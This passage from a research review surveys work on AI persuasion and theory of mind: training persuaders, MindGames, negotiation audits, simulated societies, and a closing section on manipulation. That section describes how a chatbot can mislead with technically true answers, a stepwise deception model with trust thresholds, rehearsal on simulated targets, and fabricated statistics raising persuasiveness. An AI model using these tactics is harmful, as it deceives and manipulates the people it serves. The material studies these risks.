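| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary training | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary training | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 |
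| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 31.4 |

Across the three targets, the Qwen version of ToMAP averaged 17.5 points, compared with 12.5 for GPT-4o and 17.0 for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The Llama version averaged 24.4. Much of the improvement came from ordinary training, which added 9.4 points to Llama's average, while the information about the target added another 2.6. For Qwen, each added just under 3 points.

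The information helped most reliably against the target used in training, where it added 4.5 points to Qwen's result and 4.8 to Llama's. Against Llama 3.1, it lowered Qwen's result by 1.6 points and raised Llama's by 1.2. In a later test of the Qwen version on two larger targets, it added about 4 points with Qwen3-Next-80B and made no difference with GPT-4o-mini.

Han and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using the Qwen persuader and the target from training. Without training, the extra information helped little. The small model fell from 8.4 points to 8.2, and GPT-4o rose only from 10.2 to 11.7. A persuader trained with the list of objections but no estimate of the target's attitude reached 11.9 points, less than ordinary training achieved without the list. Adding the estimates raised the score to 19.2. Replacing them with the target's true attitudes gave 19.4, so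 the persuader seems to need only a rough idea of which objections the target takes seriously.

ToMAP's advantage grew in longer conversations. When Han and colleagues extended them to ten turns each, the persuader with ordinary training stopped making progress and ToMAP finished 10.6 points ahead. Ordinary training had made the persuader repeat itself, which the list of objections helped to prevent. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because the version with objections and no attitudes also varied what it said and persuaded much less.

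### Answering a reviewer

In *Dancing in Chains*, He, Lyu and Fung (2026) trained a model to write rebuttals, which are researchers' replies to peer reviewers' criticisms of their papers. The model first uses the review to build a profile of the reviewer, covering their overall stance, tone, main concern and apparent expertise, as well as the type of problem each comment raises. It then chooses a strategy for answering one comment, and finally writes a reply using relevant passages from the paper.

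They first trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 70,000 examples written by larger models. They left out comments that called for new experiments so that the model would not learn to invent results. In a second round of training, the model graded its own analyses and replies and learned from the grades. They also rewarded it for following the format and avoiding stock phrases.

| System | Average score out of 10 |
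|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 7.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.50 |
| GPT-4.1 with instructions to use the three stages | 8.76 |
| o3 | 9.21 |
| Trained model without the reviewer profile | 9.04 |
| Trained model without the strategy | 9.31 |
| Full trained model | 9.42 |

As with ToMAP, training accounts for most of the gain. The profile adds about 0.4 points, and instructing an untrained GPT-4.1 to use the same stages adds less. These scores came from a grading model, but human reviewers also preferred the full system. Three experienced reviewers rated 100 replies without knowing their source and gave it 9.57, against 9.26 for o3.

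None of these graders had written the original reviews, so the scores measure how good a reply looks to a third party. They don't show whether the profile was accurate or whether the real reviewer would have changed their mind. A version trained to imitate real researchers' replies scored 6.35, lower than the untrained model. Perhaps researchers write poor rebuttals, or the graders reward thoroughness and polish that busy reviewers care less about.

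### Simulated customers

Training a model to persuade takes many conversations, and a new product has no customers to provide them. At the Chinese technology company Baidu, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used agents to generate the conversations in *MADS*. One agent plays a customer with an age, a job, an income and sometimes a star sign or Myers-Briggs personality type. A second tries to sell the customer something. A third labels the customer's attitude after every turn as one of 16 states, from refusal to acceptance, and rewrites the seller's instructions based on what worked.

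Li and colleagues wanted customers who would not all react alike. They measured variety by how hard it is to predict a customer's next attitude from the current one. If Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from attitude i to attitude j, the entropy for attitude i is

H = −Σ Tᵢⱼ ln Tᵢⱼ

If hesitant customers always become interested next, H is 0. If half become interested and half refuse, it is 0.69. The average over all 16 attitudes was 1.30 for customers with only basic details, 1.76 with a star sign added and 1.81 with a personality type, out of a possible 2.77. This added variety doesn't guarantee realism. Star signs increase variety because the language model has learned a stereotype for each one, but real customers don't follow these stereotypes.

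Training on simulated insurance sales made small models more persuasive in Make Me Pay, a test in which a model asks a simulated user for a donation. Mistral-7B's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, ERNIE-Lite's from 18% to 30%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 40% to 46%. But results depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. GPT-4o succeeded 36% of the time in this study, while Li and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported 1% for the same model.

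They also tried their method on real customers. In a sample of 80,000, a voice model trained on simulated conversations made a sale in 2.24% of cases, compared with 1.83% for the existing system, or about four more sales per thousand. This shows that a model trained this way can work outside the simulation. It is unclear how much the simulated customers contributed, because the two systems differed in other ways. The old system wrote text and passed it to a separate speech program, while the new one produced speech directly, and customers may have preferred its sound.

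### From simulated targets to people

A persuader that trains against a language model may learn what works on that model in particular. In ToMAP's experiments, ordinary training raised the Qwen persuader's score from 8.4 to 14.7 against the target it trained with, but lowered it from 21.5 to 16.2 against Phi-4. The choice of target can also matter more than the choice of persuader. The untrained Qwen model scored higher against Phi-4 than the version with full ToMAP training did against Qwen2.5-7B.

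Han and colleagues checked their target against human judgement. People read 100 of its conversations and guessed its final attitude on the five-point scale, and 78% of their guesses matched its reported attitude. So the target's reported attitude usually fits what it said in the conversation. The readers did not report whether the arguments had persuaded them, so this check does not show whether ToMAP works on people.

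In Cicero's games, human players were about 10 percentage points more successful than Cicero at persuading people, but less than 2 points more successful at persuading copies of Cicero. Testing only on the copies would have missed most of the difference. Cicero is an unusual target because its planner rejects proposals that would hurt its position. A language model with no planner may be easier to persuade.

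*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a closer match between simulated clients and people. People debated a language model, and simulated clients built from their profiles then debated the same model. A judge model gave the two sets of conversations similar scores. But the comparison used a single persuader, so it can't show whether scores from simulated clients would rank several persuaders in the same order as scores from people. The scores were also based on what was said in the conversations, and a person may concede a point out of politeness without changing their opinion.

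Researchers are also trying to build more realistic targets. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) keeps the target's beliefs in an explicit probabilistic model, much as the simulated patient has a separate record of what he knows. Its simulator breaks each message into separate points, updates the beliefs and then has the target reply. In the same study, language models changed human participants' opinions more than control conversations did, in both text and speech. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that effects on people vary widely with the setting. A simulator that fits one group may therefore not fit another.

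*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) uses verdicts from 446 sessions of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, to estimate how each judge weighed evidence. Simulated judges given these estimates matched the real verdicts better than those given a persona description. Persuaders trained on a mixture of simulated decision-makers also did better on new cases than those trained only on perfectly rational ones.

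In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 was more successful with human targets than with a rational bot. This may be because people are easier to persuade or because they mention what they want without being asked.

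## Whether language models use a model of the other side

Language models may persuade people without taking account of what those people think, just as a charity collector who makes the same speech at every door will get some donations. The models have learned from a vast amount of text in which people reassure one another and appeal to one another's interests, so they can write messages that sound understanding whether or not the content depends on what the particular reader thinks. A transcript doesn't show whether it does, because a stock argument and a tailored one can look alike.

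An experimenter can separate them by choosing the target's beliefs and preferences, hiding these from the persuader, and checking whether the persuader discovers and acts on them. For example, if one householder cares about animals and the next about hospitals, a charity collector who models people will ask each of them what they care about, then describe the charity's work with animals to the first and with hospitals to the second.

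### What planning theory of mind requires

Planning theory of mind means trying to change what someone believes or chooses by using an understanding of why they act. Grace had to do this to get Harold to the food truck. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* contrasts it with associative theory of mind, which links cues to behaviour without representing the beliefs and desires in between.

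In a conversation, a persuader that plans in this way has to notice what it doesn't know about the target and ask. It then has to work out how each thing it could say would change the target's mind, and say only what helps. The question about Sally's marble doesn't test whether the persuader can ask for missing information, because the story already contains everything needed to answer.

### A game that punishes saying too much

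Moore and colleagues designed a persuasion game called MindGames that requires all of this. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, such as three AI policies. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of these three attributes. It adds a point to a proposal's score for each welcome change and subtracts a point for each unwelcome one.

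The persuader tries to get the target to choose proposal A. It can see all nine effects, while the target can see only five. Software picks the effects so that the target prefers C at first, would prefer B if it saw all nine, and will choose A only if it learns two particular hidden effects and not the other two.

Suppose the target likes faster development, safer models and more trust. Based on what it already knows, A and B are worth 0 points and C is worth 1. It doesn't know that A speeds up development, that B speeds up development and raises trust, or that C makes models less safe.

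| What the persuader reveals | A | B | C | The target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, since it keeps its earlier choice in a tie |
| A speeds up development and C makes models less safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Praising A is not enough, and telling the target everything loses the game. The facts that help also depend on the target's preferences. If it disliked fast development, the first fact would count against A.

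In "revealed" games, the persuader sees what the target knows and values, so it can win with one well-chosen message. In "hidden" games, it has to ask the target for this information. The target in the first experiments is a bot that believes every fact it is told and answers questions truthfully, but volunteers nothing and ignores rhetoric. GPT-4o identifies the facts and questions in each message, and fixed rules then determine the bot's reply and choice.

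A persuader could also win by luck. Two of the nine facts help and two spoil the game, so a persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then hitting both helpful ones. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six facts. The researchers used a stricter threshold of 10% for games against the bot.

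### Good with answers, bad at asking

In the 2025 study, 124 people and several language models played against the bot. People won 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of revealed games, but in hidden games it did significantly worse than people and no better than the 10% threshold. DeepSeek-R1 showed much the same pattern, while GPT-4o and two Llama models did poorly in both kinds of game.

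The 2026 study repeated the experiment with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The model did much better than people in revealed games, winning 65% of them, and much worse in hidden games, winning 6% (p < 0.001 for both differences).

In hidden games, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. In one game, o3 argued in its first three messages that proposal A would speed up development and build public trust. It did not check whether the target wanted those things until its fourth message, and the target disliked both.

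People weren't experts either. Some never won, a few won every game, and being shown the target's mental states didn't help them. Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble with the instructions, since a player may have to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information. The human scores therefore show that some people can do this kind of planning, but probably understate how many.

Moore and colleagues also tried changing the hidden game for o1-preview. It won 20% of the original games, 60% when the prompt included an example of a successful game, and 80% when it had to choose on every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but together they suggest that o1-preview could use the answers if something led it to ask. Moore and colleagues regard knowing what to ask as part of theory of mind, and a persuader that has to be reminded to ask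 will struggle in ordinary conversation. Still, this should be easier to fix than an inability to use the answers.

### Human targets

The 2026 study then replaced the bot with people. In one experiment, targets played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that suited those values best. In another, they used their own values, which a persuader could also try to change. The researchers estimated those values from a survey.

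| Target | Game | o3's success | People's success | p-value for the difference | Games (o3, people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | < 0.001 | about 200 each |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% | < 0.001 | about 200 each |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 0.10 | 43, 44 |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% | 0.005 | 35, 62 |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 0.58 | 23, 57 |
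| Person with own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% | 0.013 | 18, 48 |

o3's lead over human persuaders was significant in the revealed games but not in the hidden ones. The samples are small because the researchers discarded every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the target's values. This removed 182 of 413 games with assigned values and 224 of 422 with real ones, on top of 99 unfinished games. The 94% is 17 wins out of 18. After a correction for testing several hypotheses at once, its p-value rises from 0.013 to 0.051, just over the usual limit.

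When the researchers added the discarded games back to the analysis, o3's lead in revealed games was clearly significant in both experiments. Its lead in hidden games also became significant in the experiment with real values. So there is fairly good evidence that o3 persuades people at least as well as ordinary people do, but the exact size of its advantage is uncertain.

o3 won half of the hidden games with assigned values while asking only 0.4 questions per game. To see how much of this success came from choosing the right facts, the researchers worked out what the bot would have done after each conversation. It would have chosen the persuader's proposal in 2% of these games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Human persuaders can evidently plan in the way needed to persuade the bot, but with human targets they, like o3, mostly won by other means.

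Part of the difference arises because the bot keeps its first choice when two proposals are equally good, while a person may give way to be agreeable. The human targets almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the bot's choice, and in 19% of games they chose a better one, so they weren't simply making mistakes. People also volunteered what they wanted, so o3 didn't have to ask.

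o3 supplied details that weren't in the game as well. In a discussion of ocean energy, the proposals said only whether energy production, marine life and local incomes would rise or fall. A target asked how one of them would help marine life, and o3 described turbine frames that serve as artificial reefs and a fund for restoring kelp. That answers the question, but it would have answered the same question from anybody.

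The researchers' own figures give little support to their suggestion that o3 may have impressed people with the sheer volume of its information. The number of facts a persuader revealed did not predict success in either experiment with human targets, and in the experiment with assigned values, persuaders who wrote longer messages succeeded less often.

### Other explanations for the hidden games

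According to the 2026 study, o3 can persuade without planning theory of mind, probably by relying on associations between situations and arguments. The researchers accept that its failure in hidden games could have other causes. o3 may be weak at planning over several messages or at tracking what it has already revealed. It may also expect partners to volunteer information, as people do in most of the text it learned from. GPT-4o may also have misread o3's messages. In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that revealed a fact and 3 of the 17 that asked about the target's mind.

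The bot's manner and GPT-4o's errors can't easily explain the whole result. o3 faced the same bot and classifier in revealed games and won 65% of them, and people faced both in hidden games and won 29%. Weak planning is harder to rule out, because a hidden game takes several good messages in the right order and a revealed game takes only one. To tell weak planning from a failure to model the other side, researchers could have o3 gather hidden facts about something without a mind, such as a faulty machine. If it made the same mistake and announced a repair before running any tests, the problem would be in how it gathers information generally.

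### Newer models and the gap between answering and acting

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of MindGames on a model newer than o3. The best models do much better on other recent tests that require them to act on what someone believes.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, turned the ExploreToM stories into a planning task. The model has to make characters hold particular beliefs by moving characters and objects between rooms. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, it can bring both of them in, send Liam out, and then move Ava. Each task also had a matching set of ordinary questions about who believes what. The table shows how often four models succeeded when the goal included a false belief.

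| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three of the models were far better at answering questions than at acting, which is a good reason to distrust question-and-answer tests of theory of mind. GPT-5 had no such gap and was the only model to beat the 40 human participants. However, its success varied more than theirs when the setting of the same task changed, for example from a hospital to a wedding.

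This doesn't contradict the MindGames result, because the task is closer to a revealed game. The model decides where the characters go and can work out what they believe from what they have seen, so it never has to ask anyone anything. GPT-5's score shows that a language model can plan how to change someone's beliefs when it has the relevant facts, as o3's 65% had already suggested.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) directly tested when models ask for information. It used a game in which players watch objects move between containers and sometimes leave the room. At the end, someone has to name what is in a container to win a point. The model can ask a player for information, tell a player something, or pass. Asking and telling each lose half a point, so the model should tell a teammate something only if the teammate is mistaken, and ask only if it may have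 missed something.

Ackerman gave the game to 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act without first writing out their reasoning, models from before mid-2025 did no better than chance. Some newer ones matched people at judging what others knew, but none could reliably tell when its own information might be out of date, so they passed when they should have asked. When they could reason in writing first, several recent models learned to ask.

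That weakness could explain the hidden games, since a persuader that doesn't notice what it is missing has no reason to ask. The explanation doesn't fit o3 perfectly, because o3 reasons before it writes. Ackerman also recruited only ten people for the human comparison group, all from online groups about AI alignment.

Ackerman's game also shows that models can correctly say what a teammate believes and still choose the wrong action. Without written reasoning, they were right 99.7% of the time about what a mistaken teammate believed, but chose the right action in only 64% of the situations that depended on telling a true belief from a false one. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, they chose correctly 97% of the time. So they understood the rules but had trouble turning a story into a record of beliefs they could act on.

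### Negotiators who know what the other side wants

Bargaining tests whether a negotiator can both find out what the other side wants and get something in return for providing it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car, covering ten terms such as price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one side received a ranked list of what mattered to the other.

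Sellers gained nothing from this list. On a scale where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is ideal, their average result fell from 0.45 without it to 0.40 with it, while the buyers' rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The sellers' loss is small enough to be chance, but a skilled negotiator should have gained. The sellers' written reasoning often named the buyer's priorities correctly and early, but they then conceded on those priorities without asking for much in return. The final price depended more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

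Cosentino and colleagues required both agents to state what they would give up and what they wanted in return before each offer. When both agents did this, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. The researchers found a similar gap between knowledge and strategy in DeepSeek-R1.

o3 used revealed information very well in MindGames, so this failure doesn't apply to every model or task. The goals differ too. A persuader in MindGames either gets its proposal or doesn't, whereas a seller who gives too much away still closes a sale, which may look like success to a model that has learned to be helpful. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) tries to train the missing skills directly, using demonstrations in which GPT-5.2 infers a partner's preferences and predicts its next move before making an offer.

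### An audit of 160 negotiations

The sellers in the car experiment had a list of the buyers' preferences. Without such a list, an agent must infer its partner's preferences from the conversation and may get them wrong. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both how accurate these inferences were and how good the resulting deals were.

Two agents negotiated a job offer or a supply contract and had to settle five issues, each with five options. Each agent had a private table showing how many points each option was worth to it. On one issue, the two sides wanted opposite things. Two others mattered more to one side than to the other, so each side could give way where it cared less. On a fourth, both sides wanted the same outcome, as when an employer and a new recruit both want an early start. The fifth mattered little to either side.

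With five options on each of five issues, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible deals, few enough for a computer to score them all. A deal is efficient if no other deal is better for one side without being worse for the other. The researchers compared the agents' deals with the average score of all the deals both sides would have accepted, which is what the agents could expect from picking one of these deals at random.

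| Measure | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Gave both sides their best option on the shared interest | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| Share of the possible joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |

The agents reached agreement in 96.2% of the 160 negotiations, after an average of about six turns. Their deals lost somewhat less value than random deals would have. But they missed the best option on the shared interest in 76.6% of deals, which is no better than chance, although they only had to notice that they wanted the same thing. Half the pairs had permission to mislead each other, and their deals were hardly worse than those of the honest pairs, so deception explains little of these poor results.

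To find out what the agents understood, Li and colleagues had a model answer questions about the finished transcripts from each negotiator's position. It identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A reader who hadn't taken part did about as well, at 53.8%.

They then gave this outside reader a points table of its own and changed nothing else. The reader named the partner's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time when its table matched the partner's, and 51.6% of the time when its table was the reverse. The transcript was identical, so a reader relying only on it would have given the same answers. Li and colleagues call this projection, which means attributing one's own preferences to somebody else and gives the right answer by accident when both sides have the same preferences.

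Projection was much stronger than the effect of style or status. Rewriting the partner's messages in an assertive rather than accommodating tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and describing the partner as senior or junior did not change it.

The last test examined beliefs about beliefs by asking the model what its partner thought the model's top priority was. The model's answer matched the partner's 72.5% of the time, but the partner's answer was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents track the conversation better than they track each other's minds.

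These two percentages don't establish that conclusion on their own. A negotiator with an excellent theory of mind would also predict its partner's mistakes, especially after misleading the partner on purpose, just as a child who passes the marble test predicts that Sally will be wrong. Because a single model answered every question for both sides, some of the agreement may also come from using the same model. The evidence from projection is more convincing because it compares two sets of answers to the same transcript.

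Li and colleagues do not name that model or the two model families that negotiated, so readers cannot tell whether the results apply to current systems. They also did not have people take part in the same negotiations. Human negotiators are known to assume conflict where none exists, so they too might have missed many of the shared interests.

The agents in the audit were often wrong about what their partner wanted, while those in the car negotiations were right but made poor use of what they knew. Both problems may occur together. When Li and colleagues divided the negotiations by how well the agents understood each other, the half with better understanding still lost 20.0% of the joint value, compared with 21.3% for the other half.

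### What this means for simulated societies

Researchers increasingly use language-model agents in place of people, for example to study how opinions spread or how a population would respond to a policy. Some results are encouraging. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.915 between the effect sizes in one simulation and those in human data.

A group can behave realistically even if its members don't. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes this in repeated games on a network, where each player can cooperate or act in its own interest. The mismatch matters when a researcher uses the simulation to try something new, because the group's behavior may then depend on why each agent acts as it does. It may not matter if the goal is only to reproduce a known overall pattern.

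Suppose a town runs a simulation to find out whether two groups of residents would settle a dispute over a park if each saw a list of what the other cared about. Agents that behave like the car sellers would make concessions after seeing the list, and the simulation would end in a settlement. Real residents might instead use the list to decide what to hold out for, so the simulation could mislead the town even if the discussions looked natural.

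Projection, in which agents assume others are like themselves, would cause a different error. In a simulated town where most people want similar things, these agents will usually be right, and a researcher who checks the simulation there will find them accurate. The same agents may misjudge one another in a divided town. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for pairs of agents with similar preferences and pairs with opposed ones.

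Removing projection entirely wouldn't make the agents more human, though. People let what they know affect their judgement of what others believe, a bias called the curse of knowledge. Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, repeated a well-known experiment on this bias with GPT-5 and did not find it. GPT-5 put the probability that a character would act on her false belief at essentially 100%, whatever GPT-5 itself knew. A simulated public that reasons this well would have fewer misunderstandings than a real one.

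Good models of other minds wouldn't be enough to make a simulation valid either. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that realistic conversations don't show that the simulated society is realistic. The outcome also depends on how the environment changes, what each agent sees, when it acts and how the simulation starts, as *ABSClaw* (2026) points out. Small technical choices can matter too. In Zhang's experiments with fictional characters, one model started leaking secrets when only the layout of the scene description changed. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for testing a simulation's robustness before treating its results as findings about people.

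If a study's conclusion depends on agents understanding one another, researchers can test that understanding with the negotiation audit. They would give the agents private preferences, have them interact, and score how well each infers what the others want, then have people do the same task for comparison. If people miss a shared interest in 30% of deals and agents miss it in 77%, the simulation will exaggerate conflict. If both miss it equally often, the agents' mistakes may help make them useful stand-ins for people.

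## How models of other minds can be used to manipulate

A persuader wins a round of MindGames by revealing two true facts and withholding two others that would have led the target to a different choice. This is harmless in a game, but a program could use the same tactic on a tenant or a patient.

### A true answer that misleads

Suppose a letting agency's chatbot is telling Omar about a flat beside a railway line. Freight trains will start running there at night next year, and his questions show that he hasn't heard about them. When he asks whether the street is quiet, the chatbot truthfully replies that the neighbours rarely complain about noise, and Omar signs the lease.

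Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, so whether the chatbot manipulated Omar depends on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Pressure doesn't apply here, because nobody used tactics such as nagging or emotional blackmail on Omar.

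In an influential version of the first account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Omar knows that the agency wants a tenant, but he doesn't know that the chatbot chose its answer to fit a gap in his knowledge. If the railway has published its new timetable, though, he could have found out easily, so the chatbot's answer may not count as manipulation under this definition. The definition also has trouble explaining why guilt trips are manipulative, since people usually notice them.

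On Robert Noggle's version of the trickery account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it dwells on something less relevant. Omar now believes he will sleep well in the flat, so the chatbot manipulated him without saying anything false. But Noggle's early version uses the manipulator's own standards, and it is hard to establish what a language model regards as a faulty belief.

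Michael Klenk's account avoids that difficulty. He thinks a manipulator is someone who influences people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. If the chatbot always gives the answer most likely to produce a signature, it manipulates Omar even when that answer is the whole truth. His account suits software that maximises a reward, because it doesn't require an intention to deceive, but it would also count a lot of ordinary advertising as manipulation.

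In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), Shlomo Cohen suspects that no definition of manipulation will work. He treats it as a matter of degree, which depends on features such as exploiting a weakness, hiding one's methods and departing from what people expect in the situation. People expect a letting agency to answer selectively, so the same answer would be more manipulative from a housing charity.

It isn't wrong under any of these accounts for the chatbot to know what Omar doesn't know. An honest adviser would need the same knowledge to tell him about the trains.

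### Working out what the target will conclude

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how an agent could find a misleading answer. Their deceiver, Donald, wants an interrogator, Ivan, to believe something that Donald thinks is false, because this serves a further goal of Donald's. When Ivan asks a question, Donald considers each possible answer in turn:

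1. He assumes that he has given the answer and that Ivan believes it.
2. He combines it with everything else he thinks Ivan believes, and works out what Ivan would conclude.
3. If this is the conclusion he wants, he estimates his chance of success.
4. If the chance is high enough, he gives the answer. Otherwise he tries another, and if none will do, he doesn't attempt to deceive.

The false belief may appear only in the second step. Omar already assumes that a street where nobody complains will stay quiet, so a true statement about the neighbours is enough to lead him to the wrong conclusion. Sarkadi and colleagues draw here on a theory of how people deceive in conversation, in which part of the information is used to convey a whole message.

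Donald's estimated chance of success is

P(success) = P(Ivan trusts him) × P(his model of Ivan is right)

The first factor also depends on how well Donald can judge Ivan's trust. Donald multiplies his estimate of that trust by his confidence in his model of Ivan. A reckless deceiver goes ahead if the product is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75. If Donald puts Ivan's trust at 0.8 and his own confidence at 0.7, the product is 0.56, so he deceives Ivan if he is reckless and stays honest if he is cautious. If his confidence rises to 0.95, the product is 0.76, and he deceives Ivan even if he is cautious. Better knowledge of the target can therefore make an honest agent deceptive without changing its goals.

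In this model, an interrogator who distrusts Donald believes the opposite of what he says, so Donald could mislead a distrustful Ivan by telling the truth. The model takes the levels of trust and confidence as given, but a real agent would have to estimate them, probably with errors.

A model of the target can also reveal a weakness. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. A persuader that knew which patients react this way could choose the wording for each one. The persuader can also rehearse by trying several messages on a simulated target and sending the real target only the one that worked best. ToMAP's training relies on simulated targets, and researchers have since tested a form of rehearsal on people.

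### Tailoring or volume

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation, and also varied how the models worked.

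| What the researchers changed | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gave the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Told the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Had software choose the most promising reply, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Had software choose the most promising reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Used a model trained with ten times as much computation | 1.59 |

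The information about the person included their initial opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, their age, gender and politics. The researchers tried three ways of using this information, and none added more than one point.

In the third and fourth rows, the persuader writes at least 12 candidates for each reply, and a second network, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picks the one it predicts will change the person's mind most. With open-weight models, this general prediction of what persuades people helped far more than details about the individual. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The chosen replies also contained more factual claims, which may explain part of the gain.

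Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. But more claims often meant more mistakes. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The mistakes themselves don't seem to have increased persuasion, since telling a model to make up evidence did not make it significantly more persuasive.

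A later experiment tested volume more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, compared language models with several groups of people. These included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

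The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The limit changed speed, length and the number of facts, so its effect can't be attributed to any one of them, but participants' ratings suggest that the number of facts mattered. Under the limit, ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much people had learned fell by about 12 points each, while ratings of feeling understood fell by about 7. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening also did no better than those who relied on facts.

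### Mixed evidence on personal information

Smaller studies have sometimes found larger effects of tailoring. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants had 81% higher odds of moving closer to their opponent's view when they debated GPT-4 with these facts than when they debated a human without them. When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were 22% higher than with the same human opponents, and the difference was not statistically significant.

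The original article also reported that GPT-4 persuaded significantly better with personal information than without it. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 49% increase in the odds (confidence interval −3% to 128%, p = 0.07), so personal information may have helped GPT-4 a lot in these debates or not at all. Human debaters did slightly but not significantly worse with it.

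The evidence on single messages is also divided. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than general ones. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no such advantage for GPT-4's political messages, even when the researchers used more personal attributes. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), tailored requests for donations raised more money than general ones in one experiment but not in another. In both experiments, requests tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones, so using a mistaken model of the target can be less effective than using none.

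Tailoring may also matter more when combined with other methods. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a debating model that used only personal information was less persuasive than a plain one, but a system that used both personal information and fabricated statistics was the most persuasive.

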